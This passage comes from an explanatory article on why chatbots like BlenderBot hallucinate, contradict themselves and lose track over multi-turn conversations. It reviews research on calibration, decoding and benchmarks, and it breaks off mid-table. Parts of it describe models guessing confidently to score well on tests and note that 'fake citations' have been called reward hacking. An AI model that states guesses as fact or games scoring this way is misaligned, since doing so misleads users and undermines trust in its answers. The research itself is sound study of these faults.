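Delayed beam search, which the researchers developed, samples the first token of each sentence and completes the sentence with beam search. It produced much more varied text than ordinary beam search, but with a moderate loss of accuracy.

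The automatic fact-checker missed most false sentences, so people also checked the continuations of 200 of the prompts. They too found that a larger share of checkable sentences was supported with beam search (65 per cent) than with sampling (41 per cent). Because both checks ranked the methods the same way, the ranking is more credible than the exact percentages.

Some remedies for repetition may reduce accuracy. Massarelli and colleagues found that blocking short repeated sequences also made text less verifiable, because it forced the decoder to choose less probable words. BlenderBot blocked repeated sequences of only three tokens. But Massarelli's experiment used long continuations of encyclopaedia entries, in which names and phrases have to recur, so the effect may be smaller in a short chat.

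### Did the chatbots learn it from people?

Researchers had tried to make chatbots more factual by training them on conversations in which one person had a source to draw on. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) checked whether people had kept to their sources in three datasets of such conversations, Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. Wizard of Wikipedia is one of the four BST tasks used to fine-tune BlenderBot.

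Two linguists read 200 randomly chosen human replies from each dataset, along with the passage each writer had seen. They marked a reply as hallucinated if any part of it went beyond the passage. In Wizard of Wikipedia, they marked 62 per cent of the replies as hallucinated, with 20 per cent wholly unsupported and 42 per cent partly so. The linguists agreed closely. Crowdworkers who judged 4,000 replies from the same dataset marked 74 per cent as hallucinated.

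The figure of more than 60 per cent includes replies that were not false, because Dziri and colleagues also counted true statements that were missing from the passage, as well as opinions, feelings and personal stories. Such personal material made up more than half of the hallucinations in each of the three datasets. A person who reads a passage about dogs may naturally talk about their own dog, but a chatbot trained on that reply learns to say that it has a dog.

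The researchers then fine-tuned three models on each dataset and had the same linguists judge their replies. GPT-2 received the passage and the conversation as one text. DoHA used a separate attention mechanism for the passage. CTRL was a version of GPT-2 trained with labels that steered it towards supported, less personal replies. The table gives the percentage of replies that were wholly or partly unsupported.

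| Writer | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

GPT-2 clearly amplified the fault. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 66 per cent of its replies were wholly unsupported, compared with 20 per cent of people's replies. The evidence for the other models is less consistent. CTRL's results on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat are within about one point of the human figures, a gap too small to mean much with 200 replies. On Wizard of Wikipedia it did far better than people, but 42 per cent of its replies were supported by the passage but unsuitable as conversation, often because they copied large parts of the passage without responding to the other speaker.

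Dziri and colleagues concluded that both the data and the models contributed to the problem. They offered possible reasons for the amplification, including the models' reliance on their own earlier output, the sampling method, and patterns learned in pre-training, but they tested none of them. The sampling explanation fits the results of Massarelli and colleagues.

The plain versions of BlenderBot were fine-tuned on Wizard of Wikipedia conversations without the Wikipedia passages, which probably taught them to state specific facts without a source to draw on. Even replies that the passages supported may have had this effect. Researchers later rewrote the unsupported replies in the dataset, but this would not solve the problem for a model that never sees the passages.

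### Confident wording and wrong answers

A wrong answer does less harm if the chatbot makes clear that it is guessing. Mielke and colleagues tested whether BlenderBot's wording made this clear. They asked the 2.7B model questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, without giving it anything to read. Three people labelled each answer as right or wrong, and as confident, doubtful or an admission of ignorance.

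BlenderBot answered only 4.8 per cent of the questions correctly. It answered 29 per cent of them confidently, and those answers were right more often than its answers overall, but still only about 14 per cent of the time. A user who believed every confident answer would usually have been wrong.

Some versions of BlenderBot were more accurate than the 2.7B model, which scored 5.0 per cent on a smaller set of questions. Removing the minimum length and the BST fine-tuning raised this to 6.9 per cent, and using the 9.4B model raised it to 8.5 per cent. Mielke and colleagues tested the 2.7B version with its usual settings because people had found it the most engaging. Using sampling instead of beam search slightly reduced accuracy, as the results of Massarelli and colleagues suggest it would.

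#### Changing the wording

The researchers then built a calibrator, a small neural network that estimates how likely an answer is to be right. They trained it on 50,000 questions with BlenderBot's answers. It used the question, the answer and BlenderBot's internal calculations, but not the correct answer. Its estimates were good. Among answers given similar chances of being right, the share that were right differed from the estimate by about two percentage points on average.

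They also fine-tuned BlenderBot to rewrite its own answers in a confident or doubtful tone. They had it use the confident tone when the calibrator's estimate was above 37.5 per cent and the doubtful tone otherwise. For example, BlenderBot had called a garron, which is a small horse, a type of lizard native to the Americas. The rewritten answer began, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of lizard," but then added, without any hedge, that Garron was also a town in France.

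In the final test of 3,793 questions, the share of confident answers that were right rose from 13.7 to 38.9 per cent, mostly because the number of confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72. These figures imply that the number of answers that were both confident and right fell from about 145 to 28, so the new version hedged most of its correct answers too. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 5.1 per cent, because the method altered the wording and added no knowledge.

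The calibrator's success shows that BlenderBot's errors were predictable, but it is weak evidence that the model internally represented the gaps in its knowledge. A calibrator that used only BlenderBot's processing of the question did almost as well as the full one, as did BERT, a separate language model given the text of the question and answer. Some kinds of question, such as those beginning with "Who" or "Which", were simply harder for BlenderBot. Later research has found better evidence of internal signals in larger models. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work in which such models estimated fairly well whether their own answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions were right.

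Mielke and colleagues also tried forcing BlenderBot to sound confident in every answer. Accuracy rose from 4.8 to 7.7 per cent, a statistically significant gain, presumably because the model gave a definite answer more often. But about 92 per cent of its confident answers were wrong. This version would have scored highest on a test that counted only correct answers.

### A statistical argument that some errors are unavoidable

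Kalai and colleagues offer a general explanation in two parts. The first concerns pre-training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They argue that any model trained this way, whether or not it writes one token at a time, will make errors even if every sentence in the text is true.

A model can avoid errors trivially by always replying "I don't know", but it would then be a bad imitation of human text. The researchers therefore ask what happens to a model that imitates text well. They compare writing a correct answer with an easier task, which is to decide whether a given answer is valid. Imagine a test in which half the answers are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. A language model can take this test if a program counts an answer as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers.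 Their result is:

error rate ≥ 2 × m − V/E − δ

Here m is the share of the test that the model gets wrong, and V is the number of valid answers to a question. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 70 per cent chance. δ is the difference between how often the model produces answers above the 1/E threshold and how often such answers occur in real text. Ordinary training tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

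A question about someone's birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. A perfectly calibrated model that misjudges 10 per cent of the test must produce errors at least 19.5 per cent of the time.

#### Why rare facts cause the most trouble

A model can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern connects a person's name with their birthday. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate for such facts depends on how many of them appear only once in the training text. Let s be the share of training examples that are the only one for their question, and N the number of examples. With a probability of at least 99 per cent:

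error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose a model is trained on 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 per cent of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18 per cent of the time.

The number of facts that appear only once in a sample helps to estimate how many never appear, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, about a fifth of the next ones will probably be new. A model that states birthdays as often as people do will have to guess the new ones. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears in many places, but a less famous person's birthday may appear only in an obituary.

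This extends an earlier result in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which did not include questions or the option of saying "I don't know". According to *Innovation* (2026), which develops the theory further, the earlier result is that a calibrated model hallucinates at about the rate at which it would encounter facts missing from its training data.

The argument makes BlenderBot's mistakes about little-known people unsurprising, but it can't provide an error rate for BlenderBot. The formulas apply to random draws from a model's full set of probabilities, whereas BlenderBot used beam search, and fine-tuning may have changed its calibration. The argument also covers only one source of error, and Kalai and colleagues mention others, such as questions unlike those in the training text. One example is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.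 BlenderBot got almost the same question wrong, telling Mielke and colleagues that a kilogram of feathers was heavier than a kilogram of stone.

### Do tests reward guessing?

Current assistants go through further training meant partly to remove false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that these assistants still guess because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while admitting ignorance has none. Only one of the ten widely used tests they examined gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

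OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

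Kalai and colleagues propose changing the main tests instead of adding more hallucination tests. Each question would state a confidence threshold t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a model's confidence in its answer is 80 per cent, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should decline. At 95 per cent confidence, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer.

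#### Objections

The arithmetic of guessing is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from scoring. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but don't separate the two experimentally. OpenAI accepts that tests do not directly cause hallucinations, but argues that developers compete on accuracy and therefore build models that guess. Such scoring can't explain the errors of BlenderBot or Meena, since neither was trained with a reward for correct answers.

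*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that test scoring encourages guessing, but adds that the people who rate answers for preference training often favour confident ones. A model trained on their ratings could learn to sound sure of itself even if every public test penalised mistakes.

Users may also prefer an answer to an admission of ignorance. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports the researcher Xing's view that people would quickly abandon a chatbot that admitted ignorance even 30 per cent of the time. The 30 per cent figure is an illustration, and the actual rate would depend on how hard the questions are. Xing also argued that estimating confidence could require much more computation, because a model would have to consider several possible answers. OpenAI replies that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. A small model with no knowledge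 of Māori, for instance, can easily decline a question in that language.

Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues respond that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did simple sums, and otherwise said "I don't know". The disagreement seems to be mostly about definitions, because a model that can't answer every question correctly can still decline to answer instead of stating something false.

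### How often do current models give false answers?

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests how well models recall facts in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. By this definition, the SimpleQA results above would give a rate of 99 per cent for o4-mini and 33 per cent for gpt-5-thinking-mini, instead of 75 and 26.

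The lowest rates on the current test are 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 14 per cent for Cohere's Command A+. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate does not require much knowledge. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports accuracy and a net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones but not refusals. A net score of 0 means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones.

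When the test first appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, but Gemini 4 Carbon reached 54.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, but its net score was 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 22 per cent of all questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it did not get right. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. Its net score was higher because it usually declined to answer, or gave only a partial answer, when it could not give the right one.

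## What is weak grounding, and how does it show in conversation?

Researchers call a chatbot's reply weakly grounded when it doesn't fit the information it should depend on. That information can be a document, as in the work of Dziri and colleagues, the conversation so far, or the chatbot's stated identity. A weakly grounded chatbot might get every fact right but ask a question the user has just answered, or it might call itself a teacher and then, three messages later, a nurse. Psychologists use "grounding" for the work two people do to make sure they understand each other, and the word can also mean the connection between language and the physical world.

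In many of these failures, the chatbot had the words it needed in its input but did not use them, so a longer memory alone would not have helped.

### Forgetting what the user said

Users sometimes told BlenderBot that they had a dog, and later it asked them what pets they had. The 128-token window could explain some of these lapses, but Roller and colleagues pointed out that the remark about the dog might still be in the window when BlenderBot asked. In that case, the model had failed to infer that someone who mentions having a dog has already answered the question. The researchers saw this fairly rarely but expected it to happen more often if people probed for it.

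Ordinary training probably does little to teach a model this inference. "What pets do you have?" is a likely question in almost any chat between strangers, and only one earlier sentence makes it inappropriate here. A model that mostly ignores that sentence will still predict most replies well.

In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) measured how much dialogue models rely on earlier turns. They trained small models on four sets of dialogues, then damaged the conversation history in ten ways, such as deleting turns, reversing their order or shuffling the words inside each one. After each change, they measured how much the model's perplexity rose, meaning how much worse it predicted the correct next reply. A small rise means the model was hardly using the information that the change destroyed.

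The table shows some of the results for DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations, and Persona Chat, in which crowdworkers play assigned characters. The recurrent network is an older design that reads text one word at a time. The first row gives the perplexity with the history intact, and the other rows give the change in perplexity when the history is altered.

| History | Transformer, DailyDialog | Transformer, Persona Chat | Recurrent, DailyDialog | Recurrent, Persona Chat |
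|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 28.73 | 40.78 | 29.65 | 42.90 |
| Turns in random order | +0.82 | +1.22 | +2.54 | +6.70 |
| Only the last turn kept | +3.28 | +1.90 | +4.76 | +4.44 |
| Words shuffled in every turn | +0.15 | +0.01 | +2.82 | +2.03 |

Shuffling the words made almost no difference to the transformer, which suggests that it treated each turn as little more than a collection of words. The recurrent network was more sensitive, but even large changes did not always affect its replies. After a conversation in a shop about buying a silk coat, it replied "How much is it?", and it gave the same reply when the researchers scrambled every sentence.

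These results do not apply directly to the three chatbots, because the transformer had two layers and the largest BlenderBot has 36. Small talk also makes the history less useful, because the last message often predicts much of the reply. The models did use the history when the task required it. In MutualFriends, where two speakers try to find a friend they have in common, keeping only the last turn raised the transformer's perplexity from 10.6 to 30.7. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that small talk rarely requires a model to use earlier turns than that such models cannot use them.

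### Contradiction

BlenderBot also sometimes contradicted itself, though Roller and colleagues noticed this less in the larger versions. They reasoned that people rarely contradict themselves in ordinary text, so a model that imitates such text will rarely do so either, unless a user says something unusual.

*I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from one of Facebook's chatbots. The chatbot told its partner it was a stay-at-home mother. When the partner asked how many children it had, it said it had none yet but planned to get married soon.

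The researchers wanted a program that could detect such contradictions, so they paid crowdworkers to write examples for training it. Each worker read part of a conversation from one of the four BST tasks, continued it so that the last message contradicted something earlier, and marked the messages involved. The workers wrote 17,713 contradictory dialogues. The researchers kept 4,121 of these for development and testing, after three other people agreed that each contained a contradiction. They added an equal number of dialogues without contradictions and named the dataset DECODE.

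They then trained two kinds of detector from RoBERTa, a language model suited to classifying text. One took the whole dialogue as input. The other, a pairwise detector, compared the last message separately with each of the same speaker's earlier messages and used the highest probability of contradiction as its result. On the crowdworkers' dialogues, the whole-dialogue detector was right 97 per cent of the time and the pairwise detector 93 per cent. On 764 dialogues between people and chatbots, half of which ended in a contradiction, accuracy fell to 70 per cent for the whole-dialogue detector and 85 per cent for the pairwise one.

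Another test, in which the researchers deleted the earlier messages that the last one contradicted, helps to explain the difference. With no contradiction left, the whole-dialogue detector classified the conversations correctly only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the pairwise detector. The whole-dialogue detector had apparently learned what deliberately contradictory messages tend to look like, without properly comparing them with the rest of the conversation.

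A test set in which half the dialogues contain a contradiction also makes a detector look more useful than it would be in practice. Only 381 of the 8,933 messages in the 764 conversations were contradictory, and even that was probably a higher share than normal, because the researchers had told some workers to provoke contradictions. The pairwise detector found 74 per cent of the contradictions, but only 24 per cent of its alarms were correct. It therefore caught about 280 contradictions and raised about 900 false alarms.

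False alarms do less harm if the detector is used only to choose among several replies. Nie and colleagues had the 2.7B BlenderBot generate candidate replies at various points in its conversations with people, and used the detector to rerank them. Human judges found contradictions in 38 per cent of ordinary beam-search replies and 32 per cent of reranked ones. With top-k sampling, reranking reduced the figure from 32 to 26 per cent.

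Beam search gained little from reranking because its candidates were often rewordings of one another, so a contradiction in one tended to appear in the rest. Sampling produced more varied candidates. Measured by the detector, reranking the sampled replies cut contradictions from 29 per cent to 1 per cent, yet people still found them in a quarter of the replies. Choosing replies by the detector's scores also lets through contradictions it can't recognise, so those scores exaggerate the improvement.

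Decoding mattered about as much as reranking. Meena's sample-and-rank method, without a detector, produced contradictions 29 per cent of the time, less often than reranked beam search. These figures don't measure how often BlenderBot contradicts itself in ordinary chat, because the researchers chose half of the test points from places where it had already done so.

### Taking on the other speaker's identity

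BlenderBot sometimes copied its partner so closely that it took on the partner's identity. In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) studied this by fine-tuning the 2.7B BlenderBot on conversations from LIGHT, a text-based fantasy game in which each speaker plays an assigned character. In one exchange, the chatbot played a guest and its partner played a thief. The thief said he meant no harm, and the chatbot replied, "I am not your friend, I am your thief!" At the mistaken word, the model gave "thief" a probability of 0.39 and "guest" 0.23.

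Crowdworkers held 100 conversations with each version of the chatbot and marked the messages in which it mistook its own identity. The original version did this in 6.5 per cent of its messages and 35 per cent of its conversations. People playing the game made the same mistake in 1.3 per cent of messages and 5 per cent of conversations.

The mistakes became slightly more common when the researchers extended the window to 1,024 tokens, enough to hold every example in full. The short window had seemed a likely cause, because the description of the character could drop out of it as the conversation went on. The table compares the longer window with some of the other remedies they tried.

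| Version | Messages with mistaken identity (%) | Conversations affected (%) | Engagingness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 128 tokens | 6.5 | 35.1 | 4.04 |
| Longer window, 1,024 tokens | 7.4 | 38.4 | 4.16 |
| Unlikelihood training | 10.5 | 43.0 | 3.87 |
| Extra training to identify the speaker | 10.0 | 49.0 | 4.21 |
| Reranking by a classifier | 5.6 | 34.7 | 4.14 |
| Extra attention to the character, 1,024 tokens | 4.0 | 23.8 | 4.34 |
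| Extra attention and reranking, 128 tokens | 2.2 | 14.7 | 4.24 |

A classifier estimated which character would say a given line. Given the setting and the full conversation, the best version picked the right character out of 427 89 per cent of the time. Reranking used such a classifier to choose the candidate reply that best fitted the chatbot's role. On its own, this helped only a little, because the candidates from beam search were too similar.

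A decoder normally attends to the whole input as it generates each token. Shuster and colleagues changed the network by adding an extra attention step that covered only the names, the character description and, in one version, the setting. Together with reranking, this reduced mistaken messages by about 65 per cent.

The model with extra training to identify speakers learned to name the right character 87 per cent of the time, yet it confused its own identity with its partner's more often than the original model did. The network evidently contained information about who was who, but this did not reliably affect the words it produced.

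### Checking that the other person has understood

Human conversation involves both keeping track of what someone said and establishing that it was understood. Herbert Clark, whose idea of common ground lies behind the open-domain paradox, described the second part with Edward Schaefer in 1989. In their account, a speaker first presents something, and the two people then establish that the listener has understood it well enough for their purposes. The listener may nod, say "I see", make a relevant next remark or ask what the speaker meant. If someone says "Meet me at the bank", the other person might ask, "The one by the river?" They can both treat the meeting place as settled only after the speaker answers.

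Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured how often language models produce such signals. They counted clarifying questions, which try to prevent a misunderstanding, and acknowledgements such as "I understand". They also counted follow-up questions, which show understanding by asking for more about what the speaker said.

They took 100 conversations from each of three collections: one of people giving emotional support, one of people teaching English and one of people trying to persuade someone to donate to charity. Each time the supporter, teacher or persuader was due to speak, they gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then classified both GPT-3.5's messages and the human ones. The table gives the percentage of messages of each kind.

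| Conversation | Writer | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | GPT-3.5 | 10.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| | People | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| English lessons | GPT-3.5 | 11.6 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| | People | 12.0 | 16.6 | 3.8 |
| Persuasion | GPT-3.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| | People | 8.2 | 6.1 | 0.3 |

On average, the model's messages were 77.5 per cent less likely than human ones to contain one of these signals. The figure for acknowledgements probably overstates the gap, because only messages that did nothing but acknowledge were counted. A reply that began "I can understand why" and then gave advice was not counted. The lack of clarifying questions is better evidence that the model replied without establishing shared understanding.

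Shaikh and colleagues examined whether the way assistants are trained causes weak grounding. Instruction tuning had no clear effect on Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model. But as preference training went on, the places where Mistral used grounding signals matched people's less and less. One likely reason is that the preference data discouraged questions, which appeared in 18 per cent of the rejected answers but only 14 per cent of the preferred ones.

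The evidence that preference training makes the signals rarer is less consistent. They became rarer in a group of Llama models, but in emotional support conversations Mistral acknowledged its partner in 19 per cent of messages after preference training, up from 12 per cent before.

Telling GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary did not solve the problem. Follow-up questions rose from 11 to 42 per cent of its messages, well above the human rate of 28 per cent. It also asked a few clarifying questions, but these coincided with people's slightly less often than chance would predict. BlenderBot's stock questions about hobbies also show that a chatbot can ask many questions without checking whether it has understood.

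### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

Roller and colleagues also tested BlenderBot with a pun on Harvard and "Hayvard", which depends on connecting the university with hay and horses. BlenderBot could give information about horses and Harvard's location. At one point it replied that it understood the joke, but its replies showed that it did not. The researchers suggested that such a model could be limited because it has no body, and so no experience of the things it talks about.

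The pun is weak evidence for this explanation. The joke depends on two words sounding alike, and BlenderBot learned from written word pieces, so it may have failed for reasons unrelated to its lack of experience with horses.

In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues argued that people can communicate because they share experience of the world, much of which never appears in text. Writers rarely explain, for instance, that a full cup spills when it tips, since readers already know. The researchers described five increasingly broad sources from which a machine could learn language: a limited collection of text, the internet, perception, physical action and social interaction. BlenderBot's training extended only as far as the internet.

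Others think text can supply more of what meaning requires. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill argue that much of a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. People can use the word "mortgage" correctly without having seen one, because they know how it relates to houses, banks and debt. A model could learn many of these relations from text.

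Some experimental evidence supports this view, even for words about perception. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared how models trained only on text represent colour words with a standard map of how people perceive colours, and found a significant correspondence. This shows that text contains some information about perceptual experience, but someone who thinks understanding requires the experience itself could accept the result and still deny that the models understand colour.

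Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as understanding. BlenderBot's mistakes can't settle that question, because a better model might explain the pun correctly after learning only from text.

### Do current models keep track over many turns?

Current models can read far longer conversations than BlenderBot could, but they still often fail to combine what a user says over several turns. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting tasks across several turns. In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will need to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and gives the other details later.

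A smaller language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal, so a model could make several attempts. The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including coding, database queries and summarising documents, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

When a task was split across several messages, scores were on average 39 per cent lower than when the model received it all in one message. Little of this drop came from information lost in the splitting, since models kept 95 per cent of their original performance when they received all the pieces together as a list. Stronger models lost nearly as much as weaker ones. The small Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5 per cent of its original performance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, kept 64.5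 per cent.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to separate aptitude from reliability. They measured a model's aptitude by its score at the 90th percentile of these runs, and its unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16 per cent, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. The models could often still solve a task, but their success varied much more between runs. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove this variation.

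The models tended to answer before they had enough information, filling the gaps with guesses. They then relied too much on their earlier answers, even after the user had supplied the missing details. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns.

Repeating the user's information helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 per cent with everything in one message and 59 per cent with the information spread over several turns. When the user repeated all the earlier details at every turn, the score rose to 65 per cent. A single recap at the end raised it to 77 per cent, but in a real conversation a program can't know which turn will be the last.

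#### Is the problem memory, ability or interpretation?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found a similar loss in a newer model, GPT-5.2. It averaged 92.7 per cent across four tasks when it received each task in one message, and 48.5 per cent when the information came in pieces. They argue that the model misjudges what the user wants because it assumes what a typical user would mean, not that it lacks the ability to solve the tasks.

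Their remedy was a mediator, a language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the assistant answers. It follows rules that another model derived from a few earlier failures. The mediator raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6 per cent and that of the smaller GPT-4o-mini from 53.6 to 73.9 per cent. With GPT-4o-mini, a tool that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation reached only 56.5 per cent, so access to the facts was evidently not the main difficulty.

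Liu and colleagues also claim that larger models and better training can't solve the problem alone, because users leave out necessary information. Their own test is a poor basis for this claim, because the simulated user had stated all the requirements by the end of each conversation, and the mediator could often reconstruct the task from them. Training also worked in *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026), which trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to a task given over several turns as they would to the same task in one message. The models reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance.

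#### When users change their minds

Real users also revise what they ask for. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) simulated this in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, using conversations of up to seven turns in which the user added details, changed details and switched tasks, twice each. GPT 5.5's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 99 to 80.5 per cent. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, its accuracy fell less, from 86 to 80 per cent, and DeepSeek V3.2's stayed at 76 per cent.

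Three of the nine models scored zero on the software test in these conversations. For GPT 5.1 at least, this score exaggerates how badly the model lost track of the request, because it often used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, largely on searching through the code. The test also had only 50 problems, so a difference of two percentage points is a single problem.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user suggests a change and then rejects it. In one example, a user buying four bags asks about buying two instead, then decides against it, so the correct total is still the price of four. The paper tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 such tasks. The table shows the average accuracy.

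| How the user presented the task | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 91.7 |
| Spread over several turns | 55.4 |
| Several turns, with added clarification | 51.0 |
| Several turns, with a change accepted | 49.9 |
| Several turns, with a change rejected | 47.4 |

When a rejected change led to a new error, the wrong answer contained the rejected detail 60 per cent of the time. The models seem to have treated some details as requirements simply because the user had mentioned them. Putting a proposal and its rejection in a single message also lowered accuracy, from 91.7 to 84.2 per cent, so the confusion did not depend entirely on having several turns. Repetition made the problem worse, and in a further test with four of the models, four rejected proposals lowered accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

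Coding was again an exception for some models. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96 per cent on coding tasks in one message and 93 per cent when the user spread them over several turns, but its score on database tasks fell from 94 to 43 per cent. Five of the eight models scored between 42 and 43 per cent on the multi-turn database tasks, although they came from different developers. This similarity suggests that the way the test presents database tasks may account for part of the drop.

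#### Evidence beyond simulated users

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses follow-up questions from real patients, and an AI judge scores the answers out of 100. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may be harder than first questions, so losing track of the conversation may not explain the whole drop.

Some models also perform worse as the text of a conversation gets longer. *FronTalk* (2026), which tests models on building web pages through conversation, distinguishes this problem from forgetting earlier requests. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled long inputs fairly well but still forgot earlier requests. Claude 4 Sonnet did better when its context was limited to 10,000 tokens instead of 30,000, but still did far worse than in single-turn tests.

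Retrieving outside information does not remove the problem either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), models answering questions that require several facts did worse over several turns, with or without retrieval. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores, but its performance fell significantly in 28 of 35 combinations of search method and dataset.

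## How much does fine-tuning on chosen conversations help?

Facebook tried to correct several of BlenderBot's failures by fine-tuning it on conversations that crowdworkers had held to demonstrate particular skills. These included keeping to one identity, discussing a subject in depth and responding to a partner's feelings, which models learn poorly from Reddit threads. Judges found the fine-tuned model much more engaging. There is little evidence that it repeated itself less or made fewer false statements. Later experiments show that fine-tuning on the wrong material can make a model less accurate.

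### The four BST datasets

ConvAI2 was meant to give chatbots a consistent personality. It extends PersonaChat, a dataset that Zhang, Dinan and colleagues described in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018). They listed three common faults of earlier chatbots: no stable personality, because the models learned from many speakers at once; no long-term memory; and vague answers such as "I don't know". The researchers blamed some of this on the lack of a good public collection of casual conversations.

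One group of crowdworkers wrote 1,155 characters, each described in at least five short sentences such as "I like swimming." The researchers then paired other workers, gave each a random character and asked them to get to know each other. In an early trial, the workers talked too much about their own characters, so the researchers told them to ask questions as well as answer them. ConvAI2 contains about 140,000 messages.

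Empathetic Dialogues, with about 50,000 messages, addresses the lack of empathy in much online discussion. In each conversation, one crowdworker described an emotional situation and the other acknowledged the speaker's feelings. Wizard of Wikipedia, with about 194,000 messages, addresses shallow talk. Pairs discussed one of about 1,250 topics with help from a program that looked up Wikipedia passages.

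A model trained on these three datasets might still not use the right skill for each message. *Can You Put it All Together* (Smith, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced the fourth, Blended Skill Talk. Pairs of workers each received two sentences about a character and continued a conversation that began with two messages from one of the other datasets. One worker in each pair also saw three suggested replies, one from a model trained on each of those datasets, and used a suggestion about a fifth of the time. Other workers labelled more than 700 of the conversations for four kinds of talk (facts, empathy, personal background and personal experiences), and over 70 per cent contained at least three.

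Smith and colleagues then trained a 256M-parameter model on different combinations of the datasets. This model chose its replies from a stored collection instead of writing them. Crowdworkers held at least 100 conversations with each version and rated it from 1 to 5. The overall rating measured how much they would like a long conversation with it.

| Fine-tuning data | Knowledge | Empathy | Overall |
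|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
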